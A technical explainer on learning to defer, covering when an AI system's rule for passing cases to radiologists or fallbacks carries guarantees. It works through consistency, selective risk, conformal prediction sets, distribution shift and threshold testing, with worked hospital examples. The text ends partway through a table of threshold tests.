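# Guarantees for learned deferral: when an AI system's rule for handing cases to people or fallbacks can be trusted

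## What is a learned deferral rule, and what could be guaranteed about it?

A deferral rule, which technical papers call a rejector, is the part of an AI system that decides, for each case, whether to use the system's own model or pass the case on. The case can go to a person, a larger and more expensive model, or a safe default. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the example of content moderation, where an algorithm filters out posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate and human moderators screen the rest. Engineers can write a deferral rule by hand, but they often train it on records of past cases, and it can then go wrong in the same ways as any other trained function.

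Suppose a hospital has 1,000 chest scans to read. A model produces a diagnosis for each one, and the deferral rule either lets that diagnosis stand or sends the scan to a radiologist. A scan whose diagnosis stands without review is an automated case, a scan that goes to the radiologist is a deferred case, and the automation rate is the share of scans in the automated group. (Papers on selective prediction call this share "coverage", which invites confusion with the coverage of prediction sets, a different quantity.)

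The subject goes back to Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970 on the trade-off between how often a classifier errs and how often it declines to answer. In the standard version, each refusal carries a fixed penalty c, so the best policy is to answer only when the chance of being right is at least 1 − c, regardless of who handles the refused cases. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) added the recipient to the problem and named it learning to defer. It proved that the older problem is the special case in which the recipient does equally well on every input. In the paper's example, a model is poor at detecting melanoma without pigment. A rule based only on the model's uncertainty would pass those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should keep them.

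*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons a model can be unreliable on a case, ambiguity and novelty. A medical scan is ambiguous if it shows a faint shadow that could be a tumour or a blood vessel, and novel if it comes from a type of scanner absent from the training data. Past cases contain plenty of evidence about ambiguity but very little about novelty, so a deferral rule that learns from them has little evidence about novel scans, which may be where a hospital most needs the rule.

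### The ideal rule

Write x for a scan, Y for its correct diagnosis, h(x) for the model's diagnosis and M for the radiologist's. If the system automates the scan, it errs with probability 1 − P(h(x) = Y | x), the chance that the model is wrong on scans like x. If it defers, it errs with probability 1 − P(M = Y | x). The error rate of the whole system is an average over scans in which one of these two probabilities counts for each scan, and the choice on one scan does not affect any other. The average is therefore lowest when the system takes the smaller probability every time, which means deferring when

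$$P(M = Y \mid x) \;>\; P(h(x) = Y \mid x).$$

Mozannar and Sontag proved this result for a classifier and a deferral rule that a developer trains together. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues proved it for a fixed model and a fixed fallback, with a penalty c for each deferral. The system should then defer only when the fallback's advantage exceeds c. Under mild conditions, setting a penalty is equivalent to limiting how many cases the system defers. If the radiologists can read at most 400 of the 1,000 scans, some value of c gives the best rule within that limit.

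If the model has a 0.95 probability of reading a scan correctly and the radiologist has a 0.97 probability, the system defers when there is no penalty for deferring, but not when the penalty is 0.05. If the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.85, it defers even with the penalty, and automating the scan would add 0.25 expected errors. If they are 0.60 and 0.50, it automates the scan despite the model's uncertainty, because the radiologist is less likely to be right.

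Nobody knows these probabilities, because an archive only records whether the model and the radiologist were right on a particular scan, not how often they would be right on similar scans. The radiologist may also know things that aren't in the image, such as the patient's history, and the rule has to predict from the image alone when that knowledge will help.

### Three ways to learn it

The simplest approach is a threshold on the model's confidence. A classifier usually gives each possible diagnosis a probability, and the system defers when the largest falls below some value. This rule uses no information about the radiologist. Jitkrittum and colleagues showed that, if the model's confidence is accurate, the threshold matches the ideal rule whenever ranking scans by the model's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the fallback. This condition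 holds if the fallback is equally accurate on every scan. It may not hold for a specialist who reads some kinds of scan very well and others at chance level, because the threshold can defer scans on which the specialist does worse than the model. Thresholds also waste deferrals on cases with randomly wrong labels, which no fallback can predict, and they can fail when the relation between input and label changes after training. Even so, they are hard to outperform in many ordinary classification tasks.

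Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as one more diagnosis. For K diagnoses the network has K + 1 outputs: a score for each diagnosis, $g_1$ to $g_K$, and a score $g_\perp$ for "defer". The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp(g_k(x))}{\sum_{j} \exp(g_j(x))},$$

where j runs over all K + 1 outputs. For a training scan with correct diagnosis y and a radiologist's recorded diagnosis m, the loss is

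$$L = -\log p_y(x) \;-\; \mathbf{1}[m = y]\,\log p_\perp(x).$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, which shrinks as the share of the correct diagnosis grows. In the second term, the factor $\mathbf{1}[m = y]$ is one if the radiologist was right and zero otherwise. On scans the radiologist got right, training therefore also pushes up the share of "defer", which competes with the correct diagnosis because all shares add up to one. On scans the radiologist got wrong, only the first term remains. In use, the system defers if "defer" scores at least as high as every diagnosis.

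Minimizing the loss leads to the ideal rule. Let e be P(M = Y | x), the radiologist's chance of being right. At the minimum, each diagnosis gets a share equal to its true probability divided by 1 + e, and "defer" gets a share equal to e divided by 1 + e. The denominators are equal, so comparing shares is the same as comparing probabilities. If two diagnoses have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and the radiologist is right with probability 0.9, the shares are about 0.42, 0.11 and 0.47, so the system defers.

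The same formula can give impossible estimates of the radiologist's accuracy. The estimate is the trained network's "defer" share divided by one minus that share, so a share of 0.6 gives an accuracy of 1.5. Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2023), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, describe this defect and note that in practice the softmax loss leads to overestimates of the expert's accuracy. They also study an alternative with a separate yes-or-no output for each expert, whose estimates always lie between zero and one.

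The third approach leaves the model unchanged and trains a separate function in a second stage. This suits a hospital that has bought a model and cannot alter it. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) cite the prohibitive cost of retraining large models as another reason for this approach. One version in Jitkrittum and colleagues' work gives each past case the value 1 if only the fallback was right, −1 if only the model was right and 0 otherwise. A regression then predicts this value from the input, and the system defers when the prediction exceeds c. The prediction directly estimates the difference in the ideal rule. Unlike the softmax approach, this one cannot steer the model towards the cases that radiologists find difficult.

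### What consistency promises

The most common theoretical result in papers on learned deferral is consistency. A training loss is consistent if, with unlimited data from one distribution and a free choice among all functions, minimising it yields the ideal rule. Mozannar and Sontag proved this for the softmax loss. Consistency is a reason to prefer one loss over another, but it does not give the hospital an error rate. Even the ideal rule could be wrong on a fifth of the scans if those scans are hard for both the model and the radiologist.

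Real training also departs from each of the conditions. A developer chooses among the functions that a network can represent, and Mozannar and Sontag write that consistency "might not guarantee much" if the ideal rule is not among them. In their experiment with linear models on synthetic data, the consistent loss did no better than a simple comparison of the model's and the expert's confidence. An altered version of the loss, which stopped training the classifier on cases that the expert got right, beat that comparison by 6.4 percentage points. Realizable consistency is a narrower requirement that the loss lead to a perfect classifier and rule whenever the available functions include such a pair. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that a broad family of losses descended from the softmax loss fails this requirement even with a single expert. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) shows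 that the learning problem is computationally hard for linear classifiers with linear deferral rules.

Consistency concerns the end point of training, not the process. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) studied training with a softmax loss that has a "defer" output for each of several experts. If six of eight experts are right on a case, it counts seven times as much in training as it would in ordinary classification. Cases on which most experts agree tend to be easy, so training concentrates on them at the expense of cases where the choice between model and expert is close.

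With a finite sample, two consistent methods can differ widely in accuracy. Mozannar and Sontag trained with two such methods on 2,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated expert who was always right on five of the classes and guessed on the others. The system was 62.3% accurate with the confidence comparison and 70.1% accurate with the softmax loss.

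The same paper does give a finite-sample bound for tasks with two possible answers. It applies to the classifier and rule with the fewest system errors on the training data, and it limits how much worse they can be on new data than the best pair available. One of the bound's several terms is $2\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/2n}$, where n is the number of training cases and δ is the probability that the bound fails. For 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, this term alone is 8.6 percentage points, about as much as the whole error rate one would hope to certify. Finding the pair with the fewest training errors is also computationally hard, which is why developers use substitutes such as the softmax loss.

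Theoretical backing has not predicted performance well on real readings either. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) tested second-stage rules on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI assistance. Rules that chose between the AI and an unassisted radiologist reached 92.0% accuracy at best, the same as the AI alone. Adding the option of showing the AI's output to the radiologist raised the best accuracy to 97.5%. That result used an ordinary classification loss, while the best result with a loss from the consistency literature was 94.4%. The dataset is small, and the researchers had to pool up to ten radiologists into one composite reader, so the ranking may not carry over to other hospitals.

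The remaining condition, a single distribution, matters most for safety. The probabilities in the ideal rule are specific to one population of scans and one radiologist. If either changes, the ideal rule can change too, and a proof of convergence to the old rule does not apply to the new one. Montreuil's doctoral thesis, *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (2026), motivates deferral by the failures of AI systems on inputs unlike their training data. Apart from its treatment of deliberate attacks on deferral systems, though, its main guarantees are of the kind discussed here, ideal routing and consistency.

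### Which errors a guarantee can limit

A guarantee that a hospital could act on gives a figure for errors, which can be counted in more than one way. Suppose the rule automates 600 of the 1,000 scans and makes 30 errors on them, then defers the other 400 to radiologists, who make 60 errors.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Automation rate | 600 / 1,000 | 60% |
| Automated-case error rate | 30 / 600 | 5% |
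| Overall automated error | 30 / 1,000 | 3% |
| System error rate | (30 + 60) / 1,000 | 9% |

The automated-case error rate, also called selective risk, matters to a patient whose scan no radiologist has seen. The overall automated error counts the same 30 mistakes against all 1,000 scans. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, call it marginal deployment risk and recommend it where total harm must stay within a fixed limit. A limit of 3% means at most 30 expected automated errors per 1,000 scans, however many are automated. A rule that automated only 60 scans and got 30 of them wrong would still meet that limit, although its automated-case error rate would be 50%. The overall automated error is the automated-case error rate multiplied by the automation rate, so it can never be the higher of the two. A limit on the automated-case error rate is therefore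 stricter than the same limit on the overall automated error, and Bai and Jin recommend it where only low-risk cases should go through without review.

Neither quantity includes the radiologists' 60 errors. The system error rate does, so a guarantee about it needs an assumption about how accurately people decide deferred cases. In the example, the radiologists are wrong on 15% of deferred scans, three times the error rate on automated scans. A sensible rule gives them the harder scans, so this difference does not show that they are worse than the model.

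A system can meet any limit on automated errors by deferring every case. Developers therefore try to automate as many cases as the limit allows, and a guarantee means little without the automation rate.

### On average, or for the calibration set in hand

The figures above are counts from one batch, but a guarantee covers future cases. The usual way to get a guarantee is to set the deferral rule's threshold using a calibration set, which consists of labelled cases not used in training. A different calibration set would have given a different threshold, so the resulting error rate depends partly on chance.

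Suppose 100 hospitals use the same model on the same kind of patients. Each sets its deferral threshold with its own calibration set and aims for an error rate of at most 5%. A guarantee on average over calibration sets means that the expected error rate is at most 5%, but one hospital may end up at 3% and another at 7%. A high-probability guarantee also limits the chance that a hospital's true error rate exceeds 5% to at most δ. With δ = 0.1, each hospital has at least a 90% chance of choosing a threshold that meets the target. Because a hospital has only one calibration set, the high-probability guarantee is closer to what it needs.

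The two can differ considerably. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) calculate the difference for the basic conformal method, which produces a set of candidate answers and limits how often the set misses the true one. For a target miss rate α and n independent calibration cases, the variance of the true miss rate from one calibration set to the next is α(1 − α)/(n + 2), if no two cases have equal scores. At a target of 5%, the standard deviation is about 2.2 percentage points with 99 calibration cases and 0.7 with 999. To get the high-probability version, one sets the target somewhat below 5%, by a margin that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

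### Exchangeability and the ways it fails

Both kinds of guarantee assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. The standard form of this assumption is exchangeability, which means that reordering the cases does not change their joint probability. A hospital can make a month's scans exchangeable by shuffling them before it calibrates the rule on the first half and applies it to the second. If it calibrates the rule in March and applies it in September, the scans are exchangeable only if nothing relevant has changed in between, which shuffling the March scans cannot ensure.

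Exchangeable cases need not be independent. If a hospital picks scans at random from a finite archive without putting any back, the scans are exchangeable, although each pick slightly changes the odds for the next. Exchangeability is enough for a guarantee on average. The high-probability guarantee needs independent cases from one distribution. Otherwise, as Angelopoulos and colleagues explain, the distribution of scores in the calibration set may not get close to the true one, no matter how many cases the set holds.

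Covariate shift occurs when the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and correct answer stays the same. For example, the hospital might start to receive scans from an intensive care unit. Suppose the 600 automated scans included 500 easy ones with 10 errors and 100 hard ones with 20. If the next 600 are half easy and half hard, and the model's error rate on each kind is unchanged, it makes 6 + 60 = 66 errors, and the automated-case error rate rises from 5% to 11%.

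Under concept shift, the relation between input and correct answer changes. For example, a new guideline might lower the size at which a nodule counts as suspicious. If 40 of the automated scans that the model correctly called normal now count as suspicious, the number of errors rises from 30 to 70, even though the images are the same. Someone has to check the answers to find the problem, because comparing new images with old ones would not reveal it.

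Expert drift is a change over time in the accuracy of the person who receives deferred cases. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. Under this definition, the distribution of images and correct answers stays the same all day while the radiologist's chance of being right on a given scan changes, so the ideal rule depends on the hour as well as the scan. A fixed rule automates the same scans regardless of the hour. If tired radiologists make 80 errors on the 400 deferred scans instead of 60, the system error rate rises from 9% to 11%, while the automated-case error rate stays at 5% and the overall automated error at 3%.

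## If prediction sets are right 90% of the time, are 90% of automated decisions right?

The coverage guarantee of conformal prediction sets holds for any model, which makes them a natural starting point for guarantees about deferral. A hospital could ask for sets that contain the correct diagnosis for 90% of scans, then automate every scan whose set contains a single diagnosis. Considerably more than 10% of those automated diagnoses can be wrong, because the 90% is an average over all scans.

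### From a score to a prediction set

The most common version, split conformal prediction, works with a finished model and a separate calibration set. The hospital first chooses a score s(x, y) that measures how badly diagnosis y fits scan x. A usual choice is one minus the probability that the model gives the diagnosis, so a diagnosis with probability 0.9 scores 0.1. For each calibration scan, the hospital computes the score of the correct diagnosis, and then it sorts these scores from smallest to largest. With n calibration scans and a target miss rate α, the threshold $\hat q$ is the score in position ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 99 scans and a target of 10%, this is the 90th smallest score. The prediction set for a new scan contains every diagnosis that scores no more than the threshold:

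$$C(x) = \{\, y : s(x, y) \le \hat q \,\}.$$

Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.7. The set then includes every diagnosis that the model gives a probability of at least 0.3. If the model's probabilities for a scan are 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, the set contains one diagnosis. If the probabilities are 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05, it contains two. If four diagnoses have a probability of 0.25 each, the set is empty.

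Set coverage can be proved by counting ranks. The set contains the correct diagnosis exactly when that diagnosis's score is at most $\hat q$, the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration scores. If the scans are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks among all the scores. It is at most $\hat q$ when no more than 89 calibration scores lie below it, so its rank must be 90 or lower. This is true of 90 of the 100 ranks, so the probability is 90%. Ties can only raise it.

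The n + 1 in the formula counts the new scan along with the old ones. It also sets a minimum size for the calibration set. With eight calibration scans and a target error rate of 10%, the threshold would be the ninth smallest of eight scores. No such score exists, so the threshold has to be infinite, and every set contains every diagnosis.

The proof assumes nothing about the model's accuracy. A poor model gives many correct diagnoses high scores, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger. The choice of score also affects the size of the sets, but not their coverage. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* calls this choice the most important practical decision, because a bad score produces sets too large to be useful.

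Like the other average guarantees, the 90% also averages over possible calibration sets. A hospital that adds scans to its calibration set and recalculates the threshold every month has a separate guarantee for each threshold but none for the whole sequence. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) provides one. With high probability, the miss rates of all the successive thresholds stay at or below α, and they approach it at a rate of $\sqrt{\log\log n / n}$, which the paper proves is the best possible.

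### The one-answer rule and its error rate

One simple deferral rule is to automate a case if its prediction set contains exactly one answer and defer it otherwise. The rule requires no data about the person who receives the deferred cases.

Take 1,000 new scans and 90% set coverage. About 100 sets may miss the correct diagnosis. If 600 scans have one-answer sets, all 100 misses may fall among them, and the automated-case error rate is then 100 / 600, or 16.7%. In general,

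$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{one answer}) = \frac{P(\text{wrong and one answer})}{P(\text{one answer})} \le \frac{\alpha}{\text{automation rate}}.$$

The numerator in the middle is the overall automated error, meaning the share of all scans that are both automated and wrong. A hospital might care about this error rate, and set coverage keeps it to at most α on average. The limit on the error rate among automated scans is weaker, and it weakens further as the rule automates fewer scans. With α at 10%, the bound reaches 100% when the rule automates 10% of scans.

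The hospital could aim for a 5% automated-case error rate by lowering α to 3%, since 0.03 / 0.6 = 0.05. But lowering α raises the threshold and enlarges the sets, so fewer scans have a single candidate. If the automation rate fell to 30%, the bound would be back at 10%. Controlling the automated-case error rate directly requires methods designed to do so.

One might hope that the worst case is rare. With only two possible answers it is the normal case, because a set that contains both answers cannot miss. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, derived the exact error rate for this situation. An empty set always misses, a two-answer set never does, and the one-answer sets must account for the rest. If the total miss rate is exactly α, then

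$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{one answer}) = \frac{\alpha - P(\text{empty})}{P(\text{one answer})}.$$

With 600 one-answer sets, 400 two-answer sets and no empty ones, the error rate among the one-answer sets is 16.7%, which equals the bound. If 40 of the 400 deferred scans have empty sets instead, those account for 40 of the 100 misses. That leaves 60 misses among the 600 one-answer sets, an error rate of 10%. With three or more possible answers, sets with several answers can also miss, so the formula gives only an upper bound.

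The equality holds for a version of conformal prediction that breaks ties at random and receives the true answer after every case. A hospital that calibrates only once needs a safety margin. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues run the predictor at a reduced level, $\tilde\alpha = \alpha - \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$, which keeps the true miss rate below α with probability at least 1 − δ. With 500 calibration cases and δ = 0.1, keeping the miss rate below 10% requires calibrating at 5.2%. Their bound for one-answer sets then uses $\tilde\alpha$ as the numerator, but it relies only on the miss rate being below α, so the safe numerator is α.

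The hospital can use the formula to estimate the error rate before it knows any correct diagnosis. It counts the empty and one-answer sets in a batch of N scans and computes (Nα − empty) / one-answer. The estimate becomes noisy at large α, where there are many empty sets and few one-answer sets. The counts also show what share of cases the system can decide. On a set of 1,055 chemicals, with a score based on the distance to the nearest similar example, no value of α gave more than about 40% one-answer sets, so the system had to turn away at least about 60% of cases.

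What the size of a prediction set indicates depends on the score used to build it. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues interpret an empty set as a sign of novelty and a two-answer set as a sign of ambiguity. But Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, note that when the score is one minus the model's probability, empty sets typically come from ambiguous inputs. If the threshold admits only diagnoses with a probability of at least 0.6, a scan with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 has an empty set, even if nothing about it is new. With some other common scores, an empty set usually means that the model is extremely confident. Empty sets are therefore not a reliable way for a hospital to detect an unfamiliar scanner.

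Researchers have also tried to increase the share of one-answer sets. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) balances this goal against keeping the average set small, while maintaining the same coverage. If the share rose from 60% to 80% at α = 0.1, the bound on the error rate among automated cases would fall from 16.7% to 12.5%, still above 10%.

### Coverage on average and within groups

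Average coverage can hide large differences between kinds of scan. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 scans come from ordinary wards and 100 from intensive care. If the sets miss the diagnosis for 45 ward scans and 55 intensive-care scans, overall coverage is 90%, but more than half of the intensive-care sets are wrong.

Group-wise coverage, also known as Mondrian conformal prediction, deals with this by calibrating each group separately. The intensive-care threshold comes only from intensive-care scans, and the rank argument applies within that group. The drawback is that each group has less calibration data. If 100 of a hospital's 1,000 calibration scans are from intensive care, that group's threshold is based on only 100 scores, so it varies more than a threshold based on all 1,000.

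Groups can be defined by the input, such as a patient's age, or by the correct answer. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues extend their error formula to each group, but the label-free estimate works only for groups defined by the input. A hospital can count the empty sets among patients over 70, but not among patients who have a tumour, because it does not yet know who those patients are. For that group, it can assume that there are no empty sets, which gives a cautious upper estimate of the error.

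Making the groups ever smaller does not lead to a guarantee for each patient. Two scans are almost never identical, so there are no calibration cases for a patient's exact scan. According to *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), conformal methods can achieve coverage on average, but not for each individual input unless the sets are degenerate.

The hospital would have difficulty calibrating the scans with one-answer sets as a separate group, because which scans are in that group depends on the threshold, and the threshold depends on the calibration scores.

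### Why selecting cases disturbs exchangeability

The rank argument works only if the new score is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. This holds for a scan drawn from the whole stream, but not for one the hospital selected because its set contains a single answer, since the calibration scores still come from both easy and hard scans.

Gazin, Heller and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control*, studied analysts who report only sets small enough to be informative. A set that contains every possible answer cannot miss the correct one, so discarding such sets removes only successes and raises the miss rate among the rest. The false coverage rate is the expected share of selected sets that miss. If only one-answer sets are selected, it is the expected error rate among automated cases. The paper's first correction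 makes the sets slightly larger until the rate is back within the limit. The second splits the calibration set and uses one part to screen out cases for which no informative set is possible. In some situations, this second correction produces smaller sets than the uncorrected method.

There is a simpler repair if the deferral rule is fixed before calibration. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, introduced it under the name D-CP. They first train a deferral rule, in their experiments with a variant of Mozannar and Sontag's softmax loss. Then they apply the rule to the calibration set, remove every case that it would defer, and compute the threshold from what remains. If a hospital has 1,000 calibration scans and the rule defers 400, the threshold for a 10% miss rate is the 541st smallest of the other 600 scores. A new scan that the rule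 does not defer has passed the same filter as those 600 scans, so they are exchangeable and the rank argument works again:

$$P(Y \in C(X) \mid \text{not deferred}) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The guarantee applies to how often the prediction set contains the right answer, among the cases that the rule does not defer. This is not the accuracy of a single automated answer, because a set can contain several answers, and in D-CP a person reads the sets. If the hospital then automated only the cases in this group whose sets contain one answer, the earlier bound would apply again.

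Babbar and colleagues considered the alternative of computing ordinary sets and deferring the cases with the largest ones. The guarantee then no longer holds, for the same reason as with the one-answer rule. They wanted to defer such cases because some sets were very large. With a network that was about 65% accurate on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, one common score gave sets of more than 15 labels for 20% of the images. With D-CP and a deferral rate of 20%, the average size of the remaining sets fell from 4.61 labels to 2.93 under that score, and from 3.26 to 2.07 under one minus the model's probability, both at α = 0.1.

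Filtering also leaves fewer scores for setting the threshold. The calibration set has to be 25% larger to keep coverage equally stable at a deferral rate of 20%, and 67% larger at 40%.

In an experiment with 60 participants, people who saw D-CP's output classified 76% of 15 images correctly, compared with 67% for people who saw ordinary conformal sets. However, the choice of images favoured D-CP. Its sets were smaller on twelve of them, and it deferred on the other three, where the ordinary set omitted the true label. On those three, participants who saw the ordinary set chose a wrong label from it 93% of the time, so a set that omits the true label can do harm even when a person makes the final decision.

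Rules that change with the data need more careful calibration than D-CP provides. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction* (2025) simulated a stream of cases with a target miss rate of 40% among the selected ones. Of the existing ways to choose matching calibration cases, only the one with a fixed selection rule met the target. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) offers a general principle for rules that depend on the data. For each new case, it keeps only the calibration cases that would have led to the same selection if put in the new case's place. These remain exchangeable with the new case, and the method sets the threshold from them alone.

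### A robot that asks for help

An early and influential use of the one-answer rule was KnowNo, a planner for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter. A language model (Google's PaLM 2 in most experiments) proposes four actions, and the system adds a fifth option for an action not on the list. Conformal prediction then selects a prediction set from these five options. If the set contains only one option, the robot acts. Otherwise it shows the set to a person, who picks the right action or stops the robot if the right action is missing.

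KnowNo guarantees a task completion rate across all scenarios, with and without help. If the person always answers correctly, the robot fails only when the prediction set misses the correct option, so a miss rate of at most α means a completion rate of at least 1 − α. In the terms used here, KnowNo limits the system error rate, but only because it assumes the person makes no errors. The guarantee is also a high-probability one, which holds for 99% of possible calibration sets of 400 scenarios. To limit failures to 15%, the robot is therefore calibrated at a miss rate of roughly 11%. This margin is smaller than the square-root formula above would require, because Ren and colleagues use the exact distribution of the miss rate.

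In a task with several steps, each action changes what the robot sees next, so the steps are not exchangeable. Errors can also accumulate over the steps. If each of five independent steps succeeded with probability 0.95, the task would succeed 77% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a complete sequence as one calibration case and score it by its worst step, the one at which the model gave the correct action its lowest probability. The resulting threshold applies at every step, so if the correct action at the worst step is in its prediction set, the correct actions at the other steps are in theirs.

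In a kitchen experiment with a target of 85%, KnowNo chose a correct plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. A simpler method, tuned to the same plan success, asked for help in 81%. Without help, the robot planned correctly in 62% of trials. When the researchers replaced PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards particular option letters, plan success stayed at 87% but the request rate rose to 86%. This matches the theory, which predicts that a worse model needs more human help but does not break the guarantee.

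The robot completed the physical task in only 76% of the kitchen trials, below the 85% target, because the guarantee assumes it perceives the objects correctly and can carry out the chosen action. The guarantee also doesn't tightly limit the mistakes the robot makes without asking. It acted alone in about a third of the trials, so the bound on its error rate in those trials is 0.15 / 0.33, or about 45%.

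### Choosing among several experts

Bary and colleagues use the prediction set to decide both whether to defer and which expert gets the case. If the set contains one label, the system uses the model's answer. If it contains several, the system compares how well each expert has told those labels apart in the past. Suppose the set for a photograph is {cat, dog}. For each expert, the system takes the past cases in which the true label and the expert's answer were both cat or dog, and computes the expert's accuracy on them. The expert with the highest accuracy gets the photograph, even if another is better overall. The method doesn't require training a deferral rule, and an operator can add an expert by supplying a small number of that person's past answers.

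They compared it with four learned methods on two image collections. CIFAR10-H contains real answers from 2,571 people. HAM10000 contains 10,000 images of skin lesions, and its nine experts are simulated. The results below are for the smallest of the three networks.

| | CIFAR10-H | HAM10000 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 91.7% | 81.2% |
| Best single expert | 99.0% | 80.6% |
| Best learned method | 99.6% | 89.2% |
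| Bary and colleagues | 99.2% | 89.6% |
| Cases deferred, best learned method | 100% | 15% |
| Cases deferred, Bary and colleagues | 49% | 39% |
| Labels per expert, learned methods | 50,000 | 8,000 |
| Labels per expert, Bary and colleagues | 1,500 | 840 |

The saving in expert labels is large, but it depends on the assumption that an expert is equally good at all cases with the same true label. A dermatologist who recognises melanoma well on pale skin but badly on dark skin violates that assumption. Learned rules can pick up such differences from the input.

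None of the accuracies in the table is guaranteed. Bary and colleagues use conformal prediction only for set coverage, and their method does not limit the chosen expert's errors. They also picked α by searching for the value with the highest accuracy on 700 labelled cases, so α is a tuning parameter rather than an error limit set in advance. If α were fixed beforehand, the one-answer bound would apply to the automated cases. With α = 0.5% and half the cases automated, their error rate would be at most 1%.

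### Sets around the deferral rule itself

In the systems above, the sets contain possible answers to the case. Fang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, apply conformal prediction to the deferral rule, on the grounds that a badly fitted rule can undermine the whole system. Their rule outputs a set or an interval instead of a single decision to defer or not. A set containing both options indicates that the data do not determine who should decide.

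In an earlier workshop version, Fang and Nalisnick built this on the loss with separate yes-or-no outputs. They tested it on CIFAR-10 for abstention and consensus prediction, and reported improvements over the standard method in both. The 2026 version adds tests on hate speech and finds that the extra information leads to safer decisions.

Conformal coverage in this design applies to whatever the deferral rule predicts, such as whether the expert will be right on a given case, and not to the final answer. If the model and the expert are both wrong on a scan, the final answer will be wrong even if the set correctly predicts who should decide. The guarantee also covers the recorded outcome, not the underlying probability. If a radiologist reads a certain kind of scan correctly 75% of the time, a set that contains only "right" is wrong for a quarter of those scans, and more calibration data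 will not change that. The error rate can also be higher among sets that contain a single option. If 700 of 1,000 sets contain a single option and coverage is 90%, as many as 100 of those 700 (14.3%) may be wrong.

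## How can the error rate among automated decisions be limited?

A limit on how often prediction sets miss the right answer across all scans weakens when a hospital looks only at the scans it automates. Several methods limit the error rate among automated cases by using calibration data to choose a confidence threshold and automating only the cases above it. As before, guarantees that hold on average require exchangeable cases, and guarantees that hold with high probability require independent ones.

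### Testing thresholds from strict to loose

Suppose the hospital wants an error rate of at most 10% among automated scans, with 90% confidence. It picks a threshold and finds 500 calibration scans above it, of which the model got 20 wrong. The observed error rate is 4%, but the true rate could be higher, because 500 scans are only a sample. If k of n scans above the threshold are wrong, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

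$$\text{upper bound} = \frac{k}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For n = 500 and δ = 0.1, the second term is 4.8 percentage points. With 20 errors, the observed rate is 4% and the bound is 8.8%, so the threshold passes. With 30 errors, the observed rate is 6% and the bound is 10.8%, so the threshold fails.

Hoeffding's inequality works for any loss between zero and one, but it is looser than necessary for simple right-or-wrong outcomes. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) also uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is based on the exact binomial distribution of the number of errors. For 30 errors in 500 scans, this bound is about 7.6%, so the threshold would pass after all. The difference matters most for small groups. Even if the model makes no errors, a threshold needs 116 calibration cases above it to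 pass a 10% target by Hoeffding's inequality, but only 22 by Clopper–Pearson.

The hospital wants the loosest threshold that passes, because it automates the most scans. A threshold with a true error rate just above 10% has up to a 10% chance of passing, but if the hospital tests 100 thresholds, the chance that at least one such threshold passes can be much higher. Dong and Shinnou correct for this by dividing δ by the number of thresholds. With 100 thresholds, the Hoeffding margin for 500 scans grows from 4.8 to 8.3 percentage points, so the threshold with 20 errors now fails, with an upper bound of 12.3%. Their proof covers this corrected version with thresholds chosen in advance, but not their pseudocode, which tries every calibration score as a threshold and omits the correction.

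Fixed-sequence testing avoids the correction. The hospital lists its thresholds from strict to loose, tests them in that order at 90% confidence, stops at the first failure, and uses the last threshold that passed.

| Confidence threshold | Calibration scans above it | Errors | Hoeffding bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 300 | 6 | 8.2% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 500 | 20 | 8.8% | Pass, selected |
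| 0.85 | 600 | 36 | 10.4% | Fail, stop |
| 0.80 | 700 | 40 | 9.8% | Not tested |

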